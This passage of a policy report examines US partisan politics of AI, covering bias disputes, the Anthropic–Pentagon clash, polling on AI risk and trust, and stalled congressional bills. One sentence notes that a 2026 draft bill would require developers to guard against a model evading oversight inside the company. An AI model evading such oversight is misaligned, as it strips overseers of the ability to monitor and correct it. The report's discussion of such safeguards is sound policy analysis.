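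Disclosure is the easiest part of the policy to defend. It lets buyers see a company's choices without requiring its chatbot to express any particular opinion, and it would apply equally to Grok. The open-ended right to test for "other factors" is much harder to justify, because a later Democratic president could use it against models that Democrats considered biased.

### The dispute with Anthropic

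Trump's dispute with Anthropic in early 2026 showed how loosely officials can accuse a company of bias. It began when the Pentagon insisted on using the company's model for "all lawful purposes", according to the law firm Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. Anthropic refused to allow the military unrestricted use. Trump called the company "radical left, woke" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Sun Media reports that Anthropic sued and that Trump later said he no longer considered the company a threat to national security.

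The disagreement was over how the military could use Claude and had little to do with the politics of Claude's answers. Claude also leaned less to the left than OpenAI's models in the tests by the Post and by Stray and colleagues. If the measured slant had been the problem, OpenAI would have been the more obvious target. A good score on a neutrality test may therefore do little to protect a company in a dispute with the government about something else.

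### What the dispute did to AI safety

The dispute over political bias has made one part of AI safety a partisan issue. Developers use much the same methods to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon and to stop it from insulting a minority, and they often call both "safety". Conservatives who saw Gemini's pictures therefore had some reason to suspect everything under that label. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also combined safety tests for the most powerful models with protections against discrimination. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office and later described its concern with equity as "toxic", according to Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI*.

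Officials in Donald Trump's second administration have treated AI safety and censorship as related problems. In a speech at a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance promised to keep American AI free from ideological bias and dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". That June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship "under the guise of national security". The administration's AI plan of July 2025 recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the federal guide to managing AI risks.

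Testing for dangerous capabilities has survived this better than content rules have. The renamed institute still examines models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and both Trump and Josh Hawley support some form of security testing. Even the GSA clause requires contractors to report within seven days any change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails.

Americans also seem to distinguish between AI safety and bias. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,756 Americans for *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* and found the strongest support for making AI accurate and safe, with less for correcting bias or promoting social ideals. Political ideology mattered most to views on promoting social ideals. A safety bill limited to dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks therefore has a better chance with Republicans than one that also covers misinformation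 or discrimination.

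## How far voters divide over AI, and why

American voters agree on some poll questions about AI and divide on others. Republicans and Democrats worry about AI in similar numbers, and majorities of both want the government to do more about it. They disagree more about how serious the danger is and whether to slow AI development because of it. The two parties' voters have also swapped positions since 2024 on whom to trust.

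### How worried each party is

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Republicans were more likely to be concerned at first, but by June 2025 the parties were about equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats (Anderson and Bishop 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The Republican figure was down from 59% in 2023, and the Democratic figure was up from 31% in 2021 and 46% in 2023.

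Nationally, the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, to 52% the next summer (Pew Research Center, 2026). It then stayed between 50% and 52% through June 2026 because Republicans became less concerned and Democrats more concerned, and the two shifts cancelled out.

In summer 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which analyses June 2026 results by age rather than party, reports that 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 47% a year earlier.

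Such a broad measure groups mildly uneasy Republicans with frightened Democrats. In September, 53% of Democrats said the risks of AI were very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). So the parties agree that there is something to worry about, but differ by 24 points on whether the risks are very serious.

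The pace of development falls somewhere in between. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that AI was moving too fast. The figures were 68% and 56% in a July YouGov survey, and 76% and 54% in a late September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago (Labow, 2026). The gap grew from 9 points to 12 to 22 in under five months.

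Some of this apparent growth in division may come from differences between the three polls, which did not offer people the same choices. Nearly everyone in the May poll picked one of the three answers about speed, while about a tenth of people in July picked none of them. AP-NORC also recruits its respondents differently from YouGov. The September gap may still be partly real, because Trump had just rejected a call by the heads of the leading laboratories for a slowdown, which gave Republicans a new reason to see the pace as acceptable.

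### What voters want the government to do

Few voters of either party want the government to leave AI unregulated. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens surveyed in February and March thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, while 8% thought it had done too much. Among Democrats, 77% said too little, as did 72% of independents and 53% of Republicans. Most people who expected AI to be equally good and bad for the country also said too little, so the demand for rules does not come only from pessimists.

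Most Trump voters want the government to set rules or principles for AI, although his administration prefers light rules. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), a May report on the news outlet's own survey, only 13% of them wanted the government to stay out of AI, and about three in four wanted either strict rules or broad principles. Dean Ball, who was lead author of the administration's AI plan before he left the White House, told Politico that Republican voters were not persuaded that having no regulation was best.

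Supporters of both parties also agree on some aims of regulation. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Labow reports that the parties' supporters held similar views on both aims and on promoting innovation, but differed on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

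Worry about AI's environmental impact has risen in both parties. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that Americans became more concerned about it over the previous year. A Republican can share that concern and still rank it below jobs or electricity supply when a pollster asks what the government should put first.

Harris and Trump voters differ more over whether to pause AI development than over whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. Politico asked more than 2,000 adults about that risk in September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Trump's put the chance at moderate or higher. About 17% of all respondents were almost certain of it, with no difference between the two groups. But 58% of Harris voters wanted to pause development,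 compared with 44% of Trump voters, while 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted to continue because of the potential benefits. At least 16% of Trump voters therefore saw a moderate or greater risk that AI could destroy humanity but did not back a pause.

Competition with China probably accounts for some of the division among voters. Politico's respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce the risk, and Trump voters in particular wanted to keep the lead (Goddard (2026), *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Other polls have found much more support for caution. In one, a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if it might cost America its lead (Swartz (2026), *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters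 favoured a careful approach, while two in ten favoured rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China (Balara (2025), *Fox News Poll*).

These results conflict less than they seem to. Fox mentioned China only as a reason to hurry, and didn't tell respondents that being careful could mean falling behind. Change Research, where Swartz works, did mention that risk, but it asked about stricter rules, which voters can support without expecting them to slow anything down. Politico asked people to accept both a slowdown and the risk that came with it, and support fell. A politician could quote any of the three polls accurately and give a different impression of what Americans want.

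### How the parties changed places on trust

The clearest partisan change concerns who should be in charge of AI. In 2024 and February 2026, Pew asked people how much confidence they had in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. The table gives the shares with little or no confidence, as reported in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Each party's figure includes independents who lean towards it.

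| Little or no confidence in | Year | All adults (%) | Republicans (%) | Democrats (%) | Republicans minus Democrats (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 2024 | 62 | 70 | 54 | +16 |
| The government to regulate AI | 2026 | 67 | 61 | 74 | −13 |
| Companies to develop and use AI | 2024 | 59 | 60 | 59 | +1 |
| Companies to develop and use AI | 2026 | 59 | 53 | 65 | −12 |

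In 2024 Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government. Two years later they were 13 points less likely. Most of this 29-point swing came from Democrats, whose doubt rose by 20 points, while doubt among Republicans fell by 9.

The swing on companies was smaller, at 13 points. The national figure was 59% in both years, even though the parties went from almost identical on the question to 12 points apart.

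Despite the reversal, Democrats still favored AI regulation more than Republicans did in an Annenberg survey that began on the same day as Pew's. Pew's question does not distinguish people who expect too much regulation from people who expect too little. A Republican who doubted the government in 2024 may have expected Joe Biden's officials to regulate AI too heavily, and a Democrat who doubts it now may expect Trump's officials to regulate it too little.

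### Three explanations for the reversal

The most obvious explanation is that people trust the government more when their own party runs it, and the timing fits well. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, Anderson and Bishop report. The question was worded differently from the one in the table, but Republicans were already the more trusting party. In the same survey, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with a third of Republicans. Democrats trusted the EU more than their own country, which suggests that they still believed in regulation but had lost confidence in the people then in office.

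Which party holds the White House explains much less about voters' views of technology companies or their worry about AI. Democrats' concern about AI rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, when Biden was president. In June 2026, 52% of voters thought big technology firms were a greater threat to the country's future than big government, while 47% thought the reverse, according to Fox News. In 2019 the figures were 35% and 58%. Trump was president both times, so a change of president cannot explain the shift, and the companies' own standing must have changed.

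A second possibility is that people judge the companies by the politics of those who run them. The best evidence comes from the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of the reputations of well-known American companies. In 2024 OpenAI's score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, according to Axios, and it had also widened for TikTok, Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic's gap was one point. Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products and issue similar warnings, so if voters were reacting to AI in general, the party gap should be about the same for both.

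The companies differed in their relations with Trump. Altman donated to his inauguration and has appeared beside him, while Anthropic infuriated the administration by keeping its safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. John Gerzema, head of the Harris Poll, told Axios that his surveys had placed large technology firms on the left for a decade, and that the AI companies had since shifted to the right "with the exception of Anthropic".

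The Anthropic figure should be read with caution, partly because far fewer people know the company's products. Gottfried and colleagues found that 6% of adults used Claude and 44% used ChatGPT, so ratings of Anthropic may come from a better-informed and less typical group. The one-point gap is also small enough that sampling error could have reversed its direction. And the comparison doesn't show whether voters are responding to what Altman and Dario Amodei believe or to what Trump has said about them, since Republicans may be adopting the president's opinion of each company and Democrats the opposite one.

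In an experiment, DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people that ChatGPT favoured the other party made it less persuasive to both Republicans and Democrats. The experiment measured persuasion, not trust in the company, but it shows that political associations can change how people respond to an AI product even when its answers stay the same.

The Washington Times (2026) overstated the Harris results when it wrote that Democrats had almost no favourable view of such companies. Anthropic ranked 15th of the 100 companies, and Democrats and Republicans rated it almost equally, so Democrats must have rated it well. In addition, 35% of Democrats told Harris that their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans.

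The remaining explanation is the oldest one, that Democrats generally want more regulation of business and Republicans want less. It accounts for both the 24-point gap in Annenberg's survey and the fact that Republicans were more doubtful than Democrats about government regulation of AI in 2024. Pew had already found a 15-point gap on regulating technology firms in general by early 2024, before Trump's return and before most voters had heard anything about the politics of AI executives.

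But a long-standing belief cannot by itself explain why people's answers reversed within two years. The belief is also weaker among Republicans than it used to be. In the Fox poll, Republicans were split over whether big technology firms or big government posed the greater threat, although very conservative voters still feared government more, by 11 points.

Each explanation therefore seems to apply to a different question. Older views on regulation best explain how many rules people want, the party in the White House best explains whether they trust the government to write them, and a company's apparent politics best explain whether they trust that company. The last two effects are hard to separate in national data because Trump took office in the same month that technology executives appeared prominently at his inauguration. Polling under a Democratic president who was on bad terms with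 OpenAI would help separate them.

### Using AI and expecting it to take jobs

Different experience of AI does not explain why the parties differ over it, although Democrats do use it more. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in Gallup's panel of American workers used AI frequently in their jobs, according to *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026). Democrats also used it for a wider range of tasks.

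The two economists then compared workers with similar levels of education, and Democrats' heavier use of AI was no longer statistically significant. When they also accounted for occupation and industry, Republicans used it slightly more. Democrats are more likely to have a degree and to work in offices where AI is useful and the employer encourages it, and this, rather than their politics, seems to explain their heavier use overall.

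Surveys suggest that Democrats worry more than Republicans about AI's effect on their work, though the size of the gap varies a good deal with the question. In Annenberg's survey, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing their job or some of their hours because of AI. In the Harris poll, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Bloom and Makridis found no significant party difference in fear of losing a job to AI through 2025, but by early 2026 they found a gap of 4.2 points, which remained after accounting for education and occupation.

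Beliefs about jobs shape which policies people will accept. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and four colleagues, reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would gain and who would lose from AI. The questions covered prices, product quality and whether AI would help workers or replace them. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups people by the overall pattern of their answers rather than by categories chosen beforehand.

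In *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, Dolan (2026) reports that the method produced four groups. One was broadly optimistic and expected lower prices and tools that make workers more productive. Another saw AI as a threat that would harm consumers and replace people's skills. Those who saw a threat preferred policies that delay job losses, such as restrictions on firms, to policies that help workers adapt, such as retraining. The groups already lined up with party preference, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division.

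An experiment by the same five researchers makes the outcome look less settled. In *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues showed 6,000 Americans and Canadians descriptions of companies' decisions, randomly varying the number of jobs, the level of prices and the cause (AI or moving work abroad) to measure the effect of each separately. People cared at least as much about prices as about jobs. They also preferred AI to offshoring, and American Democrats did so especially strongly, even though Democrats now distrust AI companies more than Republicans do. But people can prefer AI to offshoring without liking AI much.

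### Whether voters follow their leaders

On many issues, voters without a firm opinion follow what political scientists call party cues, which are signals from their party's leaders about its position. Trump has given Republicans an unusually clear cue on AI by dismissing the warnings and opposing a slowdown, yet many have not followed it.

*Trump and AI* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters in mid-September. Its one-page summary does not identify who paid for the survey. Among Republicans, 77% approved of how Trump was doing his job, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, and 42% were unsure. Asked whether they cared more about safety or innovation in AI, 73% of Republicans chose safety, close to the 80% of Democrats who did. Only 28% of Republicans thought Trump put safety first, but few seem to hold this difference in priorities against him, since only 18% disapproved of his handling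 of AI.

Democrats and Republicans split much more sharply when a question names a politician. Annenberg asked whether Harris would have done a better or worse job than Trump on eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better, a gap of 65 points, compared with 24 points on whether the government had done too little. That was still the narrowest gap of the eight. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points, and more people answered "about the same" on AI than on any other issue. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, thinks either party could benefit by convincing the public that it has the right approach.

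*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026) tested the effects of political messages about AI that carried no party label. In October and early November 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues recruited 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and randomly assigned most of them to read a statement by an invented politician. The optimistic version promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, and a balanced version combined the two. The rest read nothing. Readers had to answer questions about the text correctly before continuing.

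Among people who had read none of the statements, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement mainly affected people who had started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic one mostly raised fears about jobs among people who had started out optimistic. Both therefore moved opinion towards the middle. There was no significant difference by political ideology or between countries.

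The researchers also gave everyone a chance to support one of three real petitions on Change.org. About 45% of those who had read no statement were willing to sign one. The optimistic and balanced statements reduced that share by roughly three points, and the pessimistic statement had no significant effect. Only about 3% of the whole sample went on to sign. The researchers suggest that parties had said so little about AI because raising the subject neither mobilised supporters nor divided voters.

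Two months later, in a follow-up with 2,991 of the participants, the effects on policy views had disappeared. Such effects often fade when an experiment gives people arguments but little new information. The study also predates Trump's return, the dispute with Anthropic and the laboratories' calls for a slowdown, so its description of AI as an issue that parties avoid is out of date.

Together with Annenberg's results, it suggests that arguments about AI do not divide Americans much until someone links them to a party. Neither study can prove this. A direct test would present the same policy to everyone and change only whether a Republican or a Democratic leader supported it. Siyu Wang registered a related experiment in August 2026, but it tests something else. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang, 2026), participants first reflect on either their economic or their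 cultural group, then choose policies and divide $100 among four organisations.

Wang planned for 600 to 800 participants, enough to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups. The largest effect on support for intervention in the European team's experiment was 6.7 points, or about 0.14 standard deviations. Wang's study would probably miss an effect that small, so a null result would be weak evidence that no such effect exists.

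### Wording, sponsors and samples

Three polls in two weeks of September 2026 differed on which party voters preferred on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led Democrats by 42% to 40%, within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led. Days later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats. AP-NORC then found that 23% trusted Democrats more, 21% trusted Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

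The "neither" option probably accounts for most of the difference between the Times and AP-NORC polls. When voters had to choose between the parties, 82% named one, and when they could reject both, 44% did. The 42% who chose Republicans in the Times poll must include many people with no real confidence in the party on AI. Although the national result was even, Democrats led by 32 points among voters under 30 and Republicans led by 15 points among those aged 45 to 64.

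Offering a no-opinion option has a similar effect on Trump's ratings. In the AP-NORC poll, 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI and 67% disapproved. In *Trump and AI*, where 29% were unsure, 19% approved and 52% disapproved. The first poll covers adults and the second likely voters, but both are consistent with roughly a quarter of the public having no settled view. Many people have little to base one on. When Battiston and colleagues offered respondents three descriptions of how chatbots work and a small payment for a right answer, only 24% correctly chose prediction.

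Poll sponsors influence results mainly by choosing the question. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported a June 2026 poll by the pro-regulation AI Policy Institute in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before release. Other polls point in the same direction. But a review sounds free of drawbacks, and the question did not mention delay, expense or who would carry it out, which are the points on which Republicans and Democrats in Congress disagree.

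In January, the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group critical of the industry, instead asked voters to rate quotations from people including Altman, Marc Andreessen, David Sacks, Josh Hawley and Pope Leo (Toscano and Stone, 2026, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*). Quotations are closer to what voters hear in a campaign than abstract policy questions are. But they give the pollster a great deal of discretion in choosing them, because most public figures have said both attractive and alarming things about AI.

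Even a neutral question can mislead through its format. Since 2023, Fox News has asked voters how they feel about AI and sorted their answers into categories. The share who called it dangerous or said they were afraid fell from 16% to 10% by June 2026, while the share who called it innovative or helpful doubled to 14%. Over the same years, the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited stayed at about half. People may well be less frightened of today's AI, which about half of adults now use, but just as concerned about where it is going.

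Most of these surveys also interview different people each time, so when Democratic distrust of the government rises by 20 points, part of the change may come from people who switched parties and ktheir opinions. Only surveys that interview the same people repeatedly can separate this from people changing their minds, and those that have done so, such as the follow-up by Battiston and colleagues, cover months rather than years. None of these polls measures how much opinions about AI matter compared with the price of food when people vote, and in November 2026 the AI question on many local ballots was about data centres.

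## Why Congress passes so little

Majorities of both parties' voters want the government to do more about AI, and bills to control technology firms often have sponsors from both parties. Few of these bills become law, and most never come to a vote.

A few well-placed opponents in Congress can stop a bill that almost nobody would vote against. A bill normally starts in a committee, whose approval is only a recommendation. In the House, the Speaker and the majority leader then decide whether all members will vote on it. Members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a petition, but this requires some of the majority to defy their own leaders. In the Senate, the quick route is unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse. Otherwise the majority leader has to find 60 votes and several days of floor time. Sponsors often try to attach a bill to the annual defence bill or another bill that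 Congress has to pass, but party leaders can keep it out of those too. Every unfinished bill dies when a Congress ends after two years.

### Three popular causes that stalled

In July 2022 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have limited companies to collecting the personal data they needed for a service or for other listed purposes, and let people see, correct and delete the data companies held about them. Two disputes had blocked such a law for years. Republicans wanted preemption, meaning that the federal law would displace state privacy laws, so that companies would face one set of rules. Democrats wanted people to be able to sue companies themselves instead of relying on a regulator. The sponsors gave each side much of what it wanted.

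California, which had the strongest state privacy law, stood to lose most from that bargain. Both votes against the bill in committee came from California Democrats. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, said in September that the bill did not guarantee the same protections as her state's law, and the House never voted on it. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought its enforcement was too weak.

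Cantwell tried again to pass a national privacy law in 2024, with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who chaired the House committee. This time House Republican leaders objected, and in June the committee cancelled its vote minutes before the meeting. Civil-rights groups had already withdrawn their support because the latest draft left out protections against discrimination. Leaders of both parties said they wanted a national law, but Democratic leaders had held up the first bill.

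The Kids Online Safety Act got further, passing the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 as part of a package with new privacy rules for children. The bill's main provision, a duty of care, would have required platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms to minors, including eating disorders, suicide and compulsive use, when designing features such as recommendations and notifications. Frances Haugen's documents about Instagram had given the bill much of its momentum.

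Under the Kids Online Safety Act, what counted as a reasonable step to protect children would depend on who enforced the duty of care. Gay and transgender groups feared that conservative state attorneys general would treat posts about gender identity as harmful. They had some reason to, since the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had argued in 2023 that keeping transgender content from children protected them. Several of these groups dropped their opposition in February 2024, after the sponsors left enforcement of the duty to the FTC instead of the states. But Joe Biden's appointees then ran the FTC, and some House Republicans feared they would use the law against conservative speech. Speaker Mike Johnson said he supported the bill's aim but worried about free speech. In December the sponsors rewrote the bill with help from X, and Elon Musk endorsed the new version. Johnson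 still did not schedule a vote before that Congress ended.

Section 230, the liability shield for online services, has attracted dozens of reform bills with opposite aims, and no compromise on the amount of moderation can satisfy both sides. A 2019 proposal by Josh Hawley would have let a large platform keep its protection only if it convinced the FTC that its moderation was politically neutral, so platforms would have removed less. A 2021 proposal by three Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Amy Klobuchar, would have let victims sue platforms over paid posts and over posts involving stalking or civil-rights violations. Platforms would then have removed more, because deleting a doubtful post costs less than defending it in court.

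The two parties can agree more easily on ending Section 230 than on replacing it. In May 2024 McMorris Rodgers and Frank Pallone, her committee's senior Democrat, published a draft that would have ended the provision at the end of 2025, to force Congress and the companies to negotiate. Congress did not pass it. Each party would have had to bet on getting its own version of the replacement, and if Congress had missed the deadline, small websites would have faced the same lawsuits as Facebook with far less money to defend themselves.

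### The law that passed

The Senate passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by unanimous consent, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April 2025, and Donald Trump signed it in May. The law makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and the FTC enforces that requirement.

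Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar wrote the bill to address a harm that moderators can identify without judging anyone's politics. It did not create a right to sue, override state laws on such images or rewrite Section 230, and Meta and other large platforms supported it. The bill therefore avoided every dispute that had stopped the other three efforts. It also had help from the White House, as Melania Trump, the president's wife, campaigned for it.

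The Take It Down Act also carried the danger that people in both parties had seen in the children's bill. Civil-liberties groups warned that a 48-hour deadline, without a penalty for false complaints, would let people get lawful posts removed. In March 2025 Trump joked to Congress that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Almost every Democrat voted for it, even though Trump had just dismissed the two Democratic commissioners of the FTC, which enforces the law. Members of Congress seem willing to trust an enforcer from the other party when the law leaves that enforcer little discretion.

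A bill on the same subject as the TAKE IT DOWN Act would let victims of sexually explicit AI forgeries sue the people who make or spread them. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not acted by June, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill's main addition to the earlier law is the private lawsuit, which House Republicans have long resisted. That may explain the delay, though the earlier law also made the new bill less urgent.

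### AI legislation before the 2026 election

Congress's first serious attempt to write AI laws began with support from both parties. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held the first of nine private forums where senators heard from technology executives, researchers and campaigners. AI had not yet divided the parties as other national issues had, and the Republican leaders of both chambers backed the project, according to Kiowa County Press' *US Senate examine AI’s wide ranging impact*. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues, two of them Republicans, published a 31-page roadmap. MeriTalk's *Senate Working Group's AI Policy Roadmap Calls for $32B Funding Boost* reports that it recommended $32 billion a year of federal spending on AI and, once again, a national privacy law.

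The roadmap left legislation to the Senate's committees, where most of the bills stalled. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists bills on deceptive election material, political advertising, high-risk AI systems and personal data that failed despite support in both parties. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an advocacy group on AI policy, partly blame the closed-door hearings, arguing that the press and the public didn't learn enough to see why the bills mattered. Secrecy probably did not help, but the Kids Online Safety Act also never got a House vote, despite years of public hearings with grieving parents in the gallery.

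Ted Cruz's part in these failures is better documented. One of the stalled bills, which had industry support and sponsors from both parties, would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a permanent legal basis. According to Axios' *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review* (2024), Cruz and a few other Republicans kept it and similar measures out of must-pass legislation because he saw them as an extension of Biden's approach. He also proposed an amendment to replace the bill with a ten-year moratorium on Biden's AI order and anything like it. No other senator supported the amendment, but he did not need their support to block the bill, since a few objectors can keep a measure out of must-pass legislation.

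Under Trump, the same bill returned in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Republican Jay Obernolte, working with Lori Trahan, published in June 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft included the text on the institute, now renamed, along with bipartisan bills on fraud, whistleblowers, cybersecurity and data centre energy use.

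The draft mainly concerned frontier models, the most capable at a given time. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also have to explain how the company protects its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), responds to serious incidents and guards against a model evading oversight inside the company. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

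In exchange, the draft contained the three-year preemption that divided House Democrats, which covered state laws on developing AI models but not laws on using them. This was much the same bargain as in the 2022 privacy bill, and it met the same resistance. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the safety group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and the American Civil Liberties Union also opposed it, Roll Call reported. Industry groups had objections of their own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

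LawAI, a research institute, judged the draft more fairly than most campaigners did. It considered the draft the best federal attempt so far to govern frontier models, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers. The first change would lose votes among Republicans who want one national rule, and the second among Republicans who fear a new regulator.

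Obernolte and Trahan responded by making the bill smaller. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, took the rules on frontier models out of the larger draft. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements increase with the size of the developer. They include:

- model cards, which are short documents describing what a model does and how it performed in tests;
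- a framework for managing risks;
- independent audits;
- reports of serious safety incidents;
- continuing assessments of catastrophic risk.

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said the bill would cover only the handful of companies building the most powerful models. Coverage would depend partly on a company's research and development spending, whereas the June draft used revenue. The spending test would cover a laboratory that spends billions before it earns much, which a revenue test would miss. The sponsors could also answer the technology right's argument about compliance costs, since start-ups would be exempt. But they still wanted uniform national standards, so the dispute over state laws remained.

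The most likely bill in the Senate was a plan by Klobuchar and John Thune, the majority leader, for tests and reports on catastrophic risks. They were negotiating it with Cruz. On 10 September 2026, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce it within a week. A day later, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that disagreement had resumed over how far it should go. Progressives wanted more than the draft offered.

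Thune himself said that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*), but Cruz chaired the committee that would have to approve the text. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated, and that any committee vote would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. He and Klobuchar had written the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so they could evidently work together, and the difference this time must have been the subject.

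House leaders gave AI bills no more time. By mid-September members of the two chambers had introduced dozens of them (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on theirs. Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). Johnson said he would recall members "if we had the solution" and warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not understand. His objection has some merit, since the most prominent texts were a 269-page draft that hardly anyone would defend and a Senate bill that nobody outside the talks had read. But the Speaker can keep the objection valid indefinitely by denying bills a vote, because members have little reason to settle the details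 of a bill that will not get one.

Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for urgent action on AI and summoned his members to discuss what to do, but he did not yet have a bill. The party's AI commission had promised him a framework by the end of the year, for use if Democrats won the House. Both parties therefore had a reason to wait for the election. By late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

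### Testing four explanations

Politicians and commentators usually give one of four reasons why Congress passes so little: the parties see different problems, they distrust whoever would enforce a new law, the industry lobbies against it, or the president would veto it. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each contributed.

| Bill | How far it got | Opposed diagnoses | Distrust of the enforcer | Industry opposition | Threat of a veto |
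|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy bill, 2022 | House committee, 53–2 | Little | Some | Some | None |
| Kids Online Safety Act, 2024 | Senate, 91–3 | Some | Strong | Strong, though some firms backed it | None |
| Section 230 reform | No general reform has become law | Strong | Some | Strong | None |
| Senate AI testing bill, 2026 | Unpublished draft | Little | Some | Unclear | Strong |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2025 | Became law | None | Little | Little | None |

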